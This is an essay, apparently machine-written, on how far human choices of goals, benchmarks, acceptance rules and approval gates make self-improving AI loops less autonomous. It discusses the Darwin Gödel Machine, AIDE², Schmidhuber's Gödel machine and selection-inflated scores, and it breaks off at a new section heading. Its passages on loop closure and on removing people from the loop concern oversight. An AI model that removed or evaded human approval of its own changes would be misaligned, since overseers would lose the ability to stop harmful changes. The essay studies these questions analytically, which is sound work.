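# Human selection and autonomy in self-improving AI systems

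## The parts of a self-improvement loop and the choices people make in it

A self-improving AI system takes part in producing a better version of itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real software, so engineers instead build systems that change themselves without proof. Each new version is tested, and the changes that do well are kept.

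A repeated cycle of this sort is a self-improvement loop. Each kept version becomes the starting point for later cycles. When the gains also make the system better at producing further gains, the improvement is recursive. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system's participation in making a better version of itself or of its outputs, and notes that some evaluator has to define "better". In nearly all the work surveyed, people still audit the outcomes. Whether "self" is the right word for a loop with that much human choice depends on which choices people make, and identifying them requires examining each part of the loop.

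### One cycle, step by step

The easiest case to follow is an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue text, including computer code. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers. The scaffold, which some papers call a harness, is everything added to the model to make it an agent: instructions, tools for reading and editing files, memory, and the code that determines when to call the model again. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. When the model is frozen, θ stays the same and only Σ changes.

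AI systems can substantially change a research agent's scaffold. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a system called AIDE² that rewrites the scaffold. The changes it kept included a new policy for searching among draft solutions and a memory that compresses the agent's growing notes.

The loop sketched below simplifies the pseudocode for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

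```
Start with: one agent, a set of test tasks, a budget of T cycles
Score the starting agent and put it in the archive

Repeat T times:
  1. Pick a parent from the archive
  2. Write a changed copy of the parent's scaffold: the child
  3. Run the child on the test tasks and record its score
  4. If the child meets the acceptance rule, add it to the archive;
     otherwise drop it

Return the agent with the best score
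```

The archive stores earlier versions that can be used to produce new ones. Parent selection is the rule that picks one of them in step 1. A simple rule might divide each agent's score by one plus the number of children it already has. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks and has three children then gets a weight of 10, while an agent at 30% with no children gets 30 and is three times as likely to be the next parent. Rules like this favor versions that score well but have few children. Some loops have no archive and always build on the latest or best version.

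The improver is whatever writes the change in step 2, and it need not be the parent. Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried two arrangements in *RSI-Env*, an experimental environment for such loops. In one, each accepted version of the system writes the next change. In the other, an outside AI agent writes every change and stays the same throughout. A human programmer could also be the improver. The search space is the set of changes that the improver may make. It can be as narrow as the wording of one instruction or as wide as the whole scaffold, and Qu and colleagues also let the improver change the model's weights.

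The evaluator, which consists of the tests and scoring that measure how good a version is, performs step 3. The acceptance rule in step 4 is the automatic condition for keeping a child. The outer loop is everything around the agent being changed (parent selection, archive, evaluation, and acceptance).

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, compresses all this into two functions. Leaving out a term for randomness, they are:

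```
proposed version = U(current version, history)
next version     = J(current version, proposed version, history)
```

U is the improver. J is the selection rule, which may return the current version. The notation is useful because different parties can control U and J. A system could control U entirely, writing every line of its successor, while J remains the rule a few researchers wrote before the run.

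### Where people choose

People can step in at ten points, and at most of them they step in only once.

| Choice | What it settles | When people usually make it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the system should get better at | Once, before the run |
| Benchmark | The tasks and scoring that stand in for the goal | Once |
| Search space | What the improver may alter | Once |
| Starting agent | The version from which all others descend | Once |
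| Underlying model | The language model inside the scaffold | Once, if the model is frozen |
| Parent selection | Which version gets the next change | People write the rule once; a program applies it in every cycle |
| Archive rules | Which versions to store, and for how long | The same |
| Acceptance | Which children survive | The same, unless a person approves each change |
| Compute budget | How much money or machine time each version may use | Once, as a rule |
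| Stopping | When the run ends | Once, if people fix the number of cycles; repeatedly, if they watch the scores and decide whether to go on |

The goal and the benchmark are separate choices, though they often look like one. Qu and colleagues gave their system a named benchmark and its scores in one setting, only a broad aim such as better reasoning in a second, and no direction in a third.

The budget matters because an agent that spends more can score higher without being better designed. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatic scaffold rewriting did not consistently beat giving an agent more computation per task when both had the same budget. Srikanth and colleagues therefore held every version of their agent to the same spending limit per task.

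Acceptance rules vary most. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best version so far. Qu and colleagues require only that a new version be valid and able to run. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a stricter rule for a design that has not been built. The new version must beat the old one by a set margin on tasks it cannot access, and must also pass a safety threshold. Given the same proposals, these rules would keep quite different versions.

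People could eventually hand over any of the ten choices to the system. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that may revise its own parent selection and internal evaluation. More commonly, researchers hand over one part and keep control of the rest. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let their system rewrite the component that proposes changes, but they kept their own parent selection and evaluation fixed in their main experiments.

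People can make a choice once, before a self-improvement loop starts, or make a new one in every cycle. Srikanth and colleagues wrote their acceptance rule and then left AIDE² to run for eight days. It went through 99 proposed rewrites and kept seven, and no person ruled on any of them. If they had installed an approval gate, a point where a person must say yes before a change takes effect, someone would have decided on each promising rewrite with the latest results in view. A person at a gate can respond to things that nobody foresaw when the rule was written. Loop closure is the extent to which the steps run without a person taking part.

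Both kinds of choice can occur in one system. In *AskALCF* (2026), an assistant for supercomputer users, the repeated human input comes from experts who correct the system's answers and write down their reasons. These corrections prompt changes, and each change must then pass a check against a fixed reference set of expert judgements.

Lu argues that a single human choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the right answer to a task is 0 or 1, depending on what one person privately wants, and nobody else can reveal which. A system that must never answer wrongly has to get that information from the person or give no answer, but it only has to get it once. A human goal can therefore be indispensable to a loop that then runs for a thousand cycles without further human input.

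A choice made "once, before the run" can also involve a good deal of trial and error. Srikanth and colleagues chose the model that powers the agent under test after comparing it with more expensive ones on the same tasks they later used to decide which rewrites to keep. Although that choice technically came before the run, it was a human selection informed by results.

### Selecting and measuring

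A test is part of a self-improvement loop only if its results decide which versions survive. Other tests only help an observer judge whether the surviving versions are any good. The fact that people write most of the tests in this field therefore doesn't show that they steer every loop that is tested.

To see the difference, suppose agent A solves 20 of the 50 tasks on each of two tests, Q and R. The improver writes three children.

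| Agent | Test Q | Test R |
|---|---|---|
| A (parent) | 20 | 20 |
| B | 24 | 26 |
| C | 19 | 18 |
| D | 27 | 21 |

If the acceptance rule keeps whichever agent scores highest on Q, D survives and all later versions descend from it. If the rule uses R instead, B survives. If the researchers then run Q on B and get 24, that score doesn't affect selection, and B would still be the ancestor of all later versions if it had scored 10. Q has the same tasks, written by the same people, in both cases, but removing it would change which agents come to exist in the first case and only what the researchers know in the second.

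The two roles also differ in how far a score can be trusted. Suppose the changes have no effect and every child has a 40% chance of solving each task. The average child will solve 20 of 50 tasks, but the best of three will average about 23, and the best of twenty between 26 and 27. A loop that keeps the top scorer on Q will therefore tend to show progress on Q even when there is none. B's 24 in the second case is also noisy, but selection didn't inflate it because B wasn't chosen for that score.

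Keeping the test secret from the system does not solve this problem. Lu imagines a hidden test that consists of one task, drawn at random from a list of N and reused for every candidate. Each candidate can pass exactly one task on the list, and no two candidates can pass the same one. With N = 20, the first candidate passes with probability 1/20. After ten failures, the next passes with probability 1/10, and after nineteen, the last is certain to pass. The loop eventually finds a candidate that passes, even though it is no better than the others.

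AIDE² is the clearest real case of people keeping the two roles apart. Srikanth and colleagues built a "selection benchmark" and used its hidden scores to decide which rewrites to keep. The best score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. They then tested some of the kept rewrites on four outside benchmarks, where the final agent matched or beat a research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. This is much better evidence of improvement than the rise to 0.778, because the outside benchmarks had played no part in selection. On two of the four, including a set of machine-learning competitions, an earlier agent from step 47 did better than the final one from step 85. If the researchers had used those competitions for selection, the run might well have ended with a different agent.

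In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the loop accepted each new version if it worked, regardless of its capability scores. One run, with the broad aim of improving factual knowledge, raised accuracy on a set of short factual questions from 82% to 88%, but accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. A rule against lower science scores would have rejected that version.

A test can influence a loop even if it doesn't determine which versions are kept, because the improver may see the scores while it works. In the setting where Qu and colleagues name a benchmark and return its results, acceptance still ignores the scores, but the improver can try to raise them. So a test is outside the loop only when neither the selection rules nor the improver can use its results. Researchers can also break this separation, though more slowly, by reading the outside scores, adjusting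 a setting and starting another run.

### The question

There are four main views on which of these choices, if any, stop the process from being the system's own improvement. The strictest is that human selection disqualifies the loop, because if people decided what counts as better, and so which versions survive, the improvement is theirs and the system is only a tool. The second is that only the improver matters, so a loop qualifies if the changes it keeps alter whatever produces the next changes, no matter who wrote the tests. The third is that people's approvals and budgets make the loop faster or slower but don't make the improvements. The fourth is that autonomy is a matter of degree, not a yes-or-no question, and increases as the system takes over more of the choices in the table.

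## The view that human selection disqualifies a loop

Some researchers hold that a system improves itself only if nobody directs it. In May 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum described this as the strictest use of "recursive self-improvement", in which the system itself must generate ideas, evaluate the results and modify its own methods. Many current systems don't meet this standard because people still set the goals, define success and decide what to keep. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), a news item about the Spectrum article, also distinguishes today's AI development, with humans "still in the loop", from "true self-improving systems".

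This definition requires that the system improve the process by which it improves and that no person direct it. A program can meet one requirement without the other. AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind built in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times, and Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses it to explain self-improvement. Nobody had to judge its games, since the rules of Go determine who wins, but the program never rewrote its own learning method. The dispute over human selection concerns only the requirement that no person direct the system.

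### What its holders say

Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford in 2026, thinks algorithmic self-improvement still depends on people. The Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports two arguments that Yang made in June, days before he was due to start work at OpenAI.

Yang argues that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that down into smaller tasks by itself. Today's models can't do this, he says, so people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. He also argues that AI judges its own results poorly, and he calls verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. A loop that can't tell good changes from bad ones may stall after one cycle. The AI company Anthropic says its developers use AI to write more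 than 80% of their code, but according to Schlak they have to check it line by line because too often it doesn't work.

On this view, it matters little how much of the code AI writes. *RSI Is the New AGI* puts the AI-written share of Anthropic's code at under 5% before the company released a preview of its coding tool. AI proposes far more of the code now that the share has risen to 80%, but people are still doing the selecting if they decide which code is good enough to use.

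Both of Yang's arguments are about what current models can't do, so they would no longer apply if models became good at choosing tasks and checking work. Schmidhuber, whom Schlak also interviewed, expects future models to overcome the existing barriers. The verification problem is also worst where no automated test exists. Nobody had to check the rewrites in the AIDE² run because the researchers had built such a test.

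Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached a similar verdict in October 2025. Scientific American quotes him as saying that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'", only at AI that improves "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". (The original text of his speech, Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, has "autonomy and agency".) The magazine, not Clark, attributes this to current systems' reliance on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as progress. Clark was describing a progression from AI that was useless for AI development, through AI that slightly sped up programmers, to AI that contributes parts of its successor. His statement supports the conclusion that self-improving AI had not arrived by late 2025, but it is weak evidence that human selection was the obstacle.

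He came closer to giving a reason in May 2026, when he told the news site Axios that people outside the technology have always had to come up with the ideas that go into it (PJ Media, 2026). His point concerns who proposes changes. A loop could get all its ideas from AI and still have a person choose among them.

Jeff Clune, a senior author on the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, told Schlak that he sees about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. Yet the paper's subtitle already calls its agents self-improving. Clune evidently uses the term both for a working experiment and for something that doesn't exist yet, so researchers' usage can't settle whether human selection disqualifies a loop.

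### The argument in full

None of these people sets out the strict view as a complete argument. It can be reconstructed as follows:

1. A change is an improvement only by some standard.
2. When a loop keeps some versions and drops others, whoever applies the standard in each cycle decides the direction in which the system changes.
3. Whoever decides that direction is the one who improves the system.
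4. In today's loops, people apply the standard.
5. So people improve these systems, and the systems do not improve themselves.

The need for a standard is hard to dispute. Shorter answers may make a phone assistant better and a tutor worse.

The claim about direction is also strong, at least when the improver makes changes at random. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to finish a task, and each change is equally likely to make it one second faster or slower. Over 100 cycles with no selection, the changes cancel out on average. If someone keeps only the faster versions, the agent ends up about 50 seconds faster, and if they keep only the slower ones, it ends up about 50 seconds slower. The improver is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the selector.

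It doesn't follow that the selector does all the improving. Suppose instead that the improver studies the agent's failures and proposes 100 changes, all of them good. A person who approves every one has applied a standard 100 times, but the result would have been the same without that person. Under the third premise, the selector gets the same credit in both cases. Defending that premise requires a further reason to ignore where the good changes came from, and I can't find one in what Yang or Clark says.

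The fourth premise depends on what "apply" means. Srikanth and colleagues wrote the acceptance rule for AIDE², and a program then used it on the rewrites. If writing a rule counts as applying it, people apply the standard in nearly every loop. If only judging the versions counts, nobody applied it in that run, and the argument doesn't cover AIDE². Defenders of the strict view therefore need to specify which kind of human involvement matters. The Gödel machine is a good test of their answer because people do none of the judging.

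### How the Gödel machine accepts its own changes

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical machine with a single life of discrete time steps. Its initial program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites and proofs that they are worth making.

A proof has to start from statements that the machine takes as given. These are its axioms:

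| Axioms | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each operation changes the contents of the machine's storage |
| Reward | What operations cost, and which inputs count as reward or punishment |
| Environment | What is known in advance about how the outside world responds |
| Uncertainty and text | Standard rules of arithmetic, probability and symbol handling |
| Initial state | The machine's own starting program and data |
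| Utility | The overall goal |

The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to any combination of machine state and environment. In Schmidhuber's main example, the number is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present moment to the end of its life:

```
u(state, environment) = expected sum of future rewards
```

The design allows other goals, such as doing as well as possible in the worst case.

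The proof searcher works through a list of small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which append an axiom, a valid inference or a checked observation of the machine's own storage. If the axioms are right, no false step can enter the proof, so nobody needs to check the finished proof.

The searcher divides its time according to a starting probability for each technique. In phase i, a technique with probability P gets 2ⁱ × P steps, if that is at least one step. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. More probable techniques get more time, but every technique eventually gets as much as it needs.

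While it builds a proof, a technique can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine's program. The machine adopts the candidate only if the proof ends in a theorem of this form:

```
u(switch to the candidate at time t)  >  u(keep the present program at time t)
```

A built-in routine checks that the last line of the proof has this form and that time t hasn't passed. It then hands control to the new program, which may replace any of the old software, including the proof searcher.

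The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of every rewrite the present program might find later, because that program would go on searching if the machine kept it. A candidate that doubles the machine's speed but deletes the proof searcher passes only if the extra speed is worth more than all the later improvements the machine would lose. Schmidhuber proves on this basis that any rewrite the machine adopts is better than waiting for another one, as long as the axioms are consistent.

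In Lu's notation, the Gödel machine carries out both U, which proposes changes, and J, which selects among them. It can also change J. It may replace its axioms, the form of the theorem and the utility function, but only when it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old utility function. This prevents the machine from cheating by adopting a utility function that assigns enormous rewards for nothing.

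Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, and he accepts that in some environments it would never find a usable proof. In practice, even ordinary changes are hard to prove useful. Zhang and colleagues point out in presenting the Darwin Gödel Machine that a software-testing tool may help an agent in one setup and hinder it in another, and nobody knows how to prove in advance which will happen.

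The Gödel machine is a very pure example of a system designed to accept its own changes. Schmidhuber set out to remove the need for human effort, and he removed it from every step except the first, in which people supply all the axioms, the initial program and the starting probabilities. A later summary of the design, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), calls the goal an "arbitrary user-defined utility function".

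### The regress objection

If any human input disqualifies a system, the Gödel machine doesn't count as self-improving, because its makers chose the standard of improvement that every rewrite must meet.

Letting the machine choose its own standard wouldn't help. To choose one, it has to compare candidates, and it can compare them only by the standard it already has. It chose that standard by an earlier one, and so on back to the standard in place when it was switched on. The machine can't have chosen that first standard, because it wasn't yet running. If the first standard were picked at random, the machine's makers would still have chosen the random procedure.

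If any human selection disqualifies a loop, no machine that people build can count as self-improving, and people would hardly qualify either. A violinist who practices alone for a year judges her playing with an ear that her teachers trained, but she still does the practicing herself. Under this rule, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code, also falls in the same category as a word processor that engineers update every month, although the word "self" was meant to distinguish them.

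Someone could consistently accept this result and say that "self-improving AI" is a bad name, but that isn't Yang's or Clark's position. Both allow people to start the process but object to people having to stay involved. Yang's truly self-learning system starts with an instruction from a person. So does the system that Clark told Axios was more likely than not to exist by the end of 2028, which someone could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and then leave to do it.

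### Sparing the initial endowment

The best reply to the regress is to narrow the rule so that only human judgments about the versions the loop produces count against the system. Whatever people supply before the loop starts is allowed. Under this rule, a loop is self-improvement only if it can keep improving the system without people judging those versions.

*Continually self-improving AI* (Zitong Yang, 2026) builds this allowance into its definition, which covers a system that, "once created", can improve itself better than its human creators can improve it. Creation includes pretraining, the long and expensive phase in which a model learns from human text. After that, the system has to keep acquiring knowledge, generate its own training material and determine its own learning method. None of these conditions requires it to choose its own ultimate goal.

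One of Yang's experiments shows where the line falls. He gave a model a fixed collection of documents and trained it to write new ones related to them. Training on the old and new documents together produced a better model than training repeatedly on the old ones alone. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the gain in question-answering accuracy was about 43% of what a model got from access to 20 times as many distinct documents. For a model with 6 billion parameters, it was about 58%. People wrote the original collection, which is part of the endowment. But Yang didn't allow a stronger AI model to write the new documents, because then the improvement could have come from the stronger model. In an earlier experiment he let GPT-4 write the new documents, and he doesn't present that experiment as self-improvement.

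Schmidhuber seems to make a similar distinction. He counts the Gödel machine as self-improving even though a user defines its goal, but he describes an earlier self-modifying learner by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat as "human-assisted, non-autonomous". He doesn't explain the difference in that passage, but he probably means that Lenat's system had human help while it was running.

The amount that people contribute is a poor justification for drawing the line at selection. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so a person who ruled on all 99 of AIDE²'s proposed rewrites would have contributed at most 99 bits. The code and data that people supply before a run contain far more. Unlike the code and data, the verdicts depend on the results, so the loop can benefit from a judgment that neither the system nor its starting rules contained.

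This also gives a practical test, which is whether the system still gets better when people are removed after the first cycle. AIDE² and AlphaGo Zero pass. The Darwin Gödel Machine passes too, at least for the duration of a run. Zhang and colleagues let it produce 80 new agents, and a program added each one to the archive if its code compiled and it could still edit code. People had chosen the benchmark and the rules for the archive and parent selection, but all of that was endowment. *Hyperagents*, which can also rewrite the component that proposes changes, passes for the same reason.

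The narrower rule still excludes a lot. AskALCF fails it because its changes start from corrections that experts keep making. Development at Anthropic fails if its engineers do check AI-written code line by line before using it. A series of automatic runs can fail even if each run passes. If researchers read the results, change the acceptance rule and start again from the best agent, people direct the larger process between runs.

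The reply lets the strict view avoid the regress, but the view then can't show that all current systems fall short, because some experimental loops already meet its requirement about people. The view is much more convincing about AI companies' ordinary development work, where people still decide what to build and which changes to use.

Even the narrower rule can treat two loops differently when exactly the same versions survive in both. If a company replaces a reviewer with a program trained on 10,000 of the reviewer's past decisions, the program might always give the verdict that the reviewer would have given. The rule would still disqualify the loop with the reviewer and accept the loop with the program. A defender of the rule can answer that their verdicts would differ once something truly new came up, because the reviewer could rethink the standard and the program could only extend the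 old one. That is a fair answer, but it makes the objection depend on whether the standard can be rethought, not on human selection as such. A reviewer who only applies a checklist written before the run adds nothing that a program couldn't, so there is no good reason to disqualify a loop for including that reviewer.

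## The view that only a changing improver matters

On the view that only a changing improver matters, recursion and autonomy are separate properties. A loop is recursive if the changes it keeps alter whatever makes the later changes, and it is autonomous to the extent that no person directs it. A loop can therefore run for years without a person and never get better at improving things, while one with a person at every step can get better at it in each cycle.

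The idea predates today's language models. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who in the 2000s defined recursive self-improvement as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve. They describe three levels that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. At the lowest level, a program changes its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. At the middle level, it gets better at its tasks by a fixed method, and the gains shrink over time. At the top level, the method of improvement also gets better. None of the levels depends on who approves the changes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top level.

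### The formal definition

Chengshuai Yang (a different researcher from Zitong Yang, who takes the strict view) gives the criterion a compact form in his proposal for self-aware agents:

```
A' = I(A, D, B)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The agent as it stands, including its weights, prompts, memory, tools and goals |
| D | The agent's past experiences, each with a record of where it came from |
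| B | A limit on the resources that the improvement may use |
| I | The improvement operator, which is the procedure that turns A, D and B into a changed agent |
| A' | The changed agent |

The process is recursive when accepted changes alter the improver I or its "effective search space", the changes that the improver can actually reach. Suppose the improver can only reword the agent's instructions, and an accepted change then lets it write new tools too. Later candidates can include tools, which earlier candidates could not. An agent that answers the same prompt about its mistakes after every task doesn't qualify as recursive, however long it continues, because the improver stays the same.

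Yang says that altering the improver, I, changes the distribution of future candidates, but this can't be the whole test because the candidates also depend on the agent, A. If the agent stores a note about last week's failures, its next candidates will probably differ even though I hasn't changed. The definition therefore works only if someone can distinguish the agent from the improver. This is easy when a separate program writes the changes, but hard in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where coding agents edit their own code, so improving an agent's coding also changes the improver. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classes loops whose outer rules stay largely fixed as precursors to recursive self-improvement, and notes that self-modifying agents may still depend on a fixed procedure for generating and evaluating changes.

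The definition also refers to "accepted" changes without specifying who accepts them. Yang calls the agent he designed recursively self-improving, even though it can't change the tests or the acceptance thresholds, and its owner must approve any change to its founding mission.

A weakness of the formula is that it requires I to change but not to get better. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets two stricter conditions. The next revision has to be better because of what the system kept from earlier ones, and the improver has to use its own gains to improve itself again.

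They illustrate the difference with a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. Its grasping improves if an expert teaches it a recovery movement or if the robot corrects its model of what a secure grip feels like. If the robot keeps choosing the wrong kind of repair, it has to change how it learns, for instance which attempts it collects and how it judges them. This counts as recursion only if knowledge of why earlier repairs worked also improves how the robot makes its next change to the learning procedure. Luo and colleagues found robot systems that changed an improver's knowledge or tools, but no physical study that isolated a gain due to recursion.

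### Autonomy as a further claim

Recursive improvement can happen without a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) allows for it to happen through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure working together.

They reserve "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for a stronger possibility, in which AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction. Such systems could still depend on people for electricity and hardware. Anyone who makes the stronger claim has to specify how much people are involved, and where. Evidence that AI helps with research isn't enough to support either claim, since a tool can save researchers time without leading to a better tool.

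*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which examines how AI might progress from human-level to superhuman ability, makes a similar separation. In a footnote, it uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process of improvement is self-referential. It treats full autonomy as something that could make the process more explosive. By contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes both properties in the term "recursive self-improvement", which it applies to a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

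Surveys of the field also treat the properties separately. Chen and colleagues classify systems by what they improve and, separately, by whether a person takes part in the loop. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats loop closure as a separate dimension. It defines recursion more broadly than Yang's formula does, because it includes changes to the procedures that evaluate or admit later updates as well as to those that generate them.

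Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, separates three properties in a table and gives each its own standard of evidence. In simplified form:

| Property | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Autonomy over improvement | The agent itself selects lasting changes to a mechanism that governs later revisions |
| Practical effectiveness | Successors perform better or cost less, with the same starting point, resources and assessment |
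| Greater computational reach | A proof that the successor can solve an exact yes-or-no task that no program could solve with the earlier resources, and that it keeps the earlier resources |

Computational reach is what a program could work out with unlimited time and memory. Self-rewriting alone can't extend it. If a computer can carry out every rewrite, a single fixed program can simulate the whole history, including each replacement of the improver, and arrive at the same answers. Rewriting might still make an agent a million times faster. Access to a new source of answers could extend an agent's reach even if its code never changed.

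The table doesn't fully separate recursion from autonomy. Its first row requires a lasting change to the mechanism that the agent itself selected. If an engineer selected the change, the agent fails the row even if the change lasts. Someone who thinks only a changing improver matters has to split these two requirements and count just the lasting change as evidence of recursion.

### Two invented cases

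Two imaginary banks show how much depends on this split. Each has an agent that answers customers' emails.

At the first bank, a program runs every night without supervision. It gives a frozen language model the agent's current instructions and asks for a better version, always with the same prompt. It tests the new version on 200 old emails and keeps whichever version scores higher. After a year, the agent answers 160 of the emails correctly, up from 120. The program itself has not changed, and only the instructions carry over from one night to the next. If the bank restored the original instructions, the program would be no better at improving them the second time.

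At the second bank, the agent can also rewrite its proposer, the code that produces its proposals, and an engineer approves or rejects every change. At first, 10 of every 100 proposals raise the test score. The engineer approves a change that makes the agent study the emails it failed on before it writes a proposal, and the figure rises to 15. The improved proposer then suggests trying each draft on a few emails first. She approves that too, and the figure rises to 20. To check that the changes to the proposer caused the gain, she gives the original and latest versions the same starting agent and budget. The latest version still produces twice as many useful changes.

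| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person judge the versions? | No | Yes, all of them |
| Does the improver get better? | No | Yes |
| Verdict if human selection disqualifies a loop | Qualifies | Doesn't qualify |
| Verdict if only the improver matters | Doesn't qualify | Qualifies |

The two views lead to opposite verdicts. Neither loop qualifies under the strict definition that IEEE Spectrum described, because each meets only one of its two requirements. Both views have merit, since measuring the proposer is useful for predicting whether progress at the second bank will speed up, while looking at what the engineer does is more useful for finding out whether anyone there could stop a harmful change.

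One of Lu's experiments resembles the first bank. A program had to learn a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions, while an editing procedure revised its list of questions. Partway through, the researcher changed which inputs came up most often. After that change, the revised list determined the answers for about 50% of inputs, averaged over the stages before learning was complete, compared with 9% for an unrevised list. The editing procedure never changed, so these gains came without recursion, and Lu does not claim evidence that the improver improved itself. A simple method that picked a fresh set of questions from the current sample did slightly better, at 53%, with much less computation.

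### Does a research laboratory count?

If a recursive loop can include people, an ordinary research laboratory seems to qualify. Its staff build software that speeds up their research, and the research leads to better software. A society that uses its tools to make better tools is doing much the same. A definition that covers both may not identify anything special about AI.

Some writers accept that a laboratory can count as a recursively improving system. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that recursive improvement has already begun, through many specialized tools and the researchers who combine them, and rejects the older picture of a single machine that rewrites itself. One of its examples is software that automatically calculates gradients, which show how to adjust a model's weights to reduce its errors. Researchers had previously derived gradients by hand for each family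 of models, and automating this work helped make modern AI possible. This position is consistent, but it means that recursive improvement in this sense did not arrive suddenly.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also lets researchers belong to the system, but asks how strong the feedback is. His model reduces the answer to a ratio:

```
R = χa / σ
```

Here *a* measures how strongly a small gain in AI capability would raise later research productivity if nothing reduced the effect. χ is the fraction of that effect that remains after testing, review and integration, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later cycles when R is above 1, and its effect dies away when R is below 1.

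Suppose that a is 3 and σ is 2. R is then 0.75 if half of the effect survives and 1.2 if 80% survives, and the laboratory amplifies its own progress only in the second case. People may review everything in both cases. Burtsev notes that χ can be high with a lot of human participation, as long as review is efficient, and low in a highly autonomous workflow whose outputs keep failing their tests. In his basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing R, so a laboratory can advance quickly without amplifying its own progress.

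This is a good answer to the complaint that the definition makes every busy laboratory look the same. It doesn't exclude toolmaking societies, since someone could ask the same question about their tools.

Excluding them requires drawing a boundary around the system. Suppose the engineer at the second bank writes all the changes herself and gets better at it with practice, while the agent's ability to propose changes stays the same. The bank as a whole has a better improver, but the agent doesn't. The agent also fails Luo and colleagues' first condition, because nothing it retained made the next revision better. The results of Lu's theory also depend on a declared boundary, which determines whether a teacher's answers count as part of the system or as outside help. Evidence that a laboratory is recursive therefore doesn't establish that its AI is recursive.

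Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest a stricter sense of "self", arguing that complete autonomous self-improvement probably requires a system to recover and modify an adequate description of its own workings. This requirement would exclude a tool that has no access to its own design, even if its makers understand it. It might also exclude current language models, since the researchers found no evidence that any of them has complete access of this kind. But their argument is about full autonomy, so someone who holds the improver view doesn't have to accept this requirement as a condition for recursion.

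### Whose improvement is it?

When the engineer at the second bank approves a proposer, she affects every change that follows, not just the agent's next answers to emails. Suppose she has to choose between a proposer that mostly finds ways to make the agent faster and one that mostly finds ways to make it more accurate. That single approval could determine what the agent is like a hundred cycles later. A recursive loop can therefore increase the influence of human selection, which makes it odd to say that only the improver matters.

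One reply is that recursion was never meant to settle who deserves the credit. If "self" describes only the loop's structure, the second bank's loop is recursive whether the achievement belongs to the engineer, the agent or both. This reply works, but it leaves a lot unanswered. It doesn't refute someone who says that the engineer keeps choosing the agent's direction and so the agent isn't improving itself, since that claim is about autonomy.

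A more ambitious reply is to measure the engineer's contribution. The bank could rerun the loop from the same starting point with an automatic test in her place. If the test keeps equally good proposers, her approvals added little to the agent's performance, but if the loop drifts towards fast, careless answers, her judgment was important. Lu warns that a stronger final agent doesn't show which part of the process improved, so the comparison has to hold the starting agent, the resources and the assessment fixed. The result still wouldn't settle how to divide the credit when the proposer and the engineer are both necessary.

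*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* uses a broader definition, in which the mechanism of improvement includes the procedures for evaluating and admitting changes. The engineer's role is irrelevant to recursion under the narrower definition, but here she is part of the mechanism. Since the loop has improved how it generates changes but not how it selects them, the bank has made only part of its improvement process recursive.

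## The view that people only set the pace

The engineer at the second bank might matter only because everyone has to wait for her. On this view, people in a loop affect how long each cycle takes but not what it produces. A loop with a person in it is still self-improvement, only slower, and removing the person would bring the same results sooner.

Hardly any writers say outright that people only set the pace. Many more assume it, often in a single phrase or in how they structure a forecast. Some of them also describe people doing things that contradict it.

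### Who holds it

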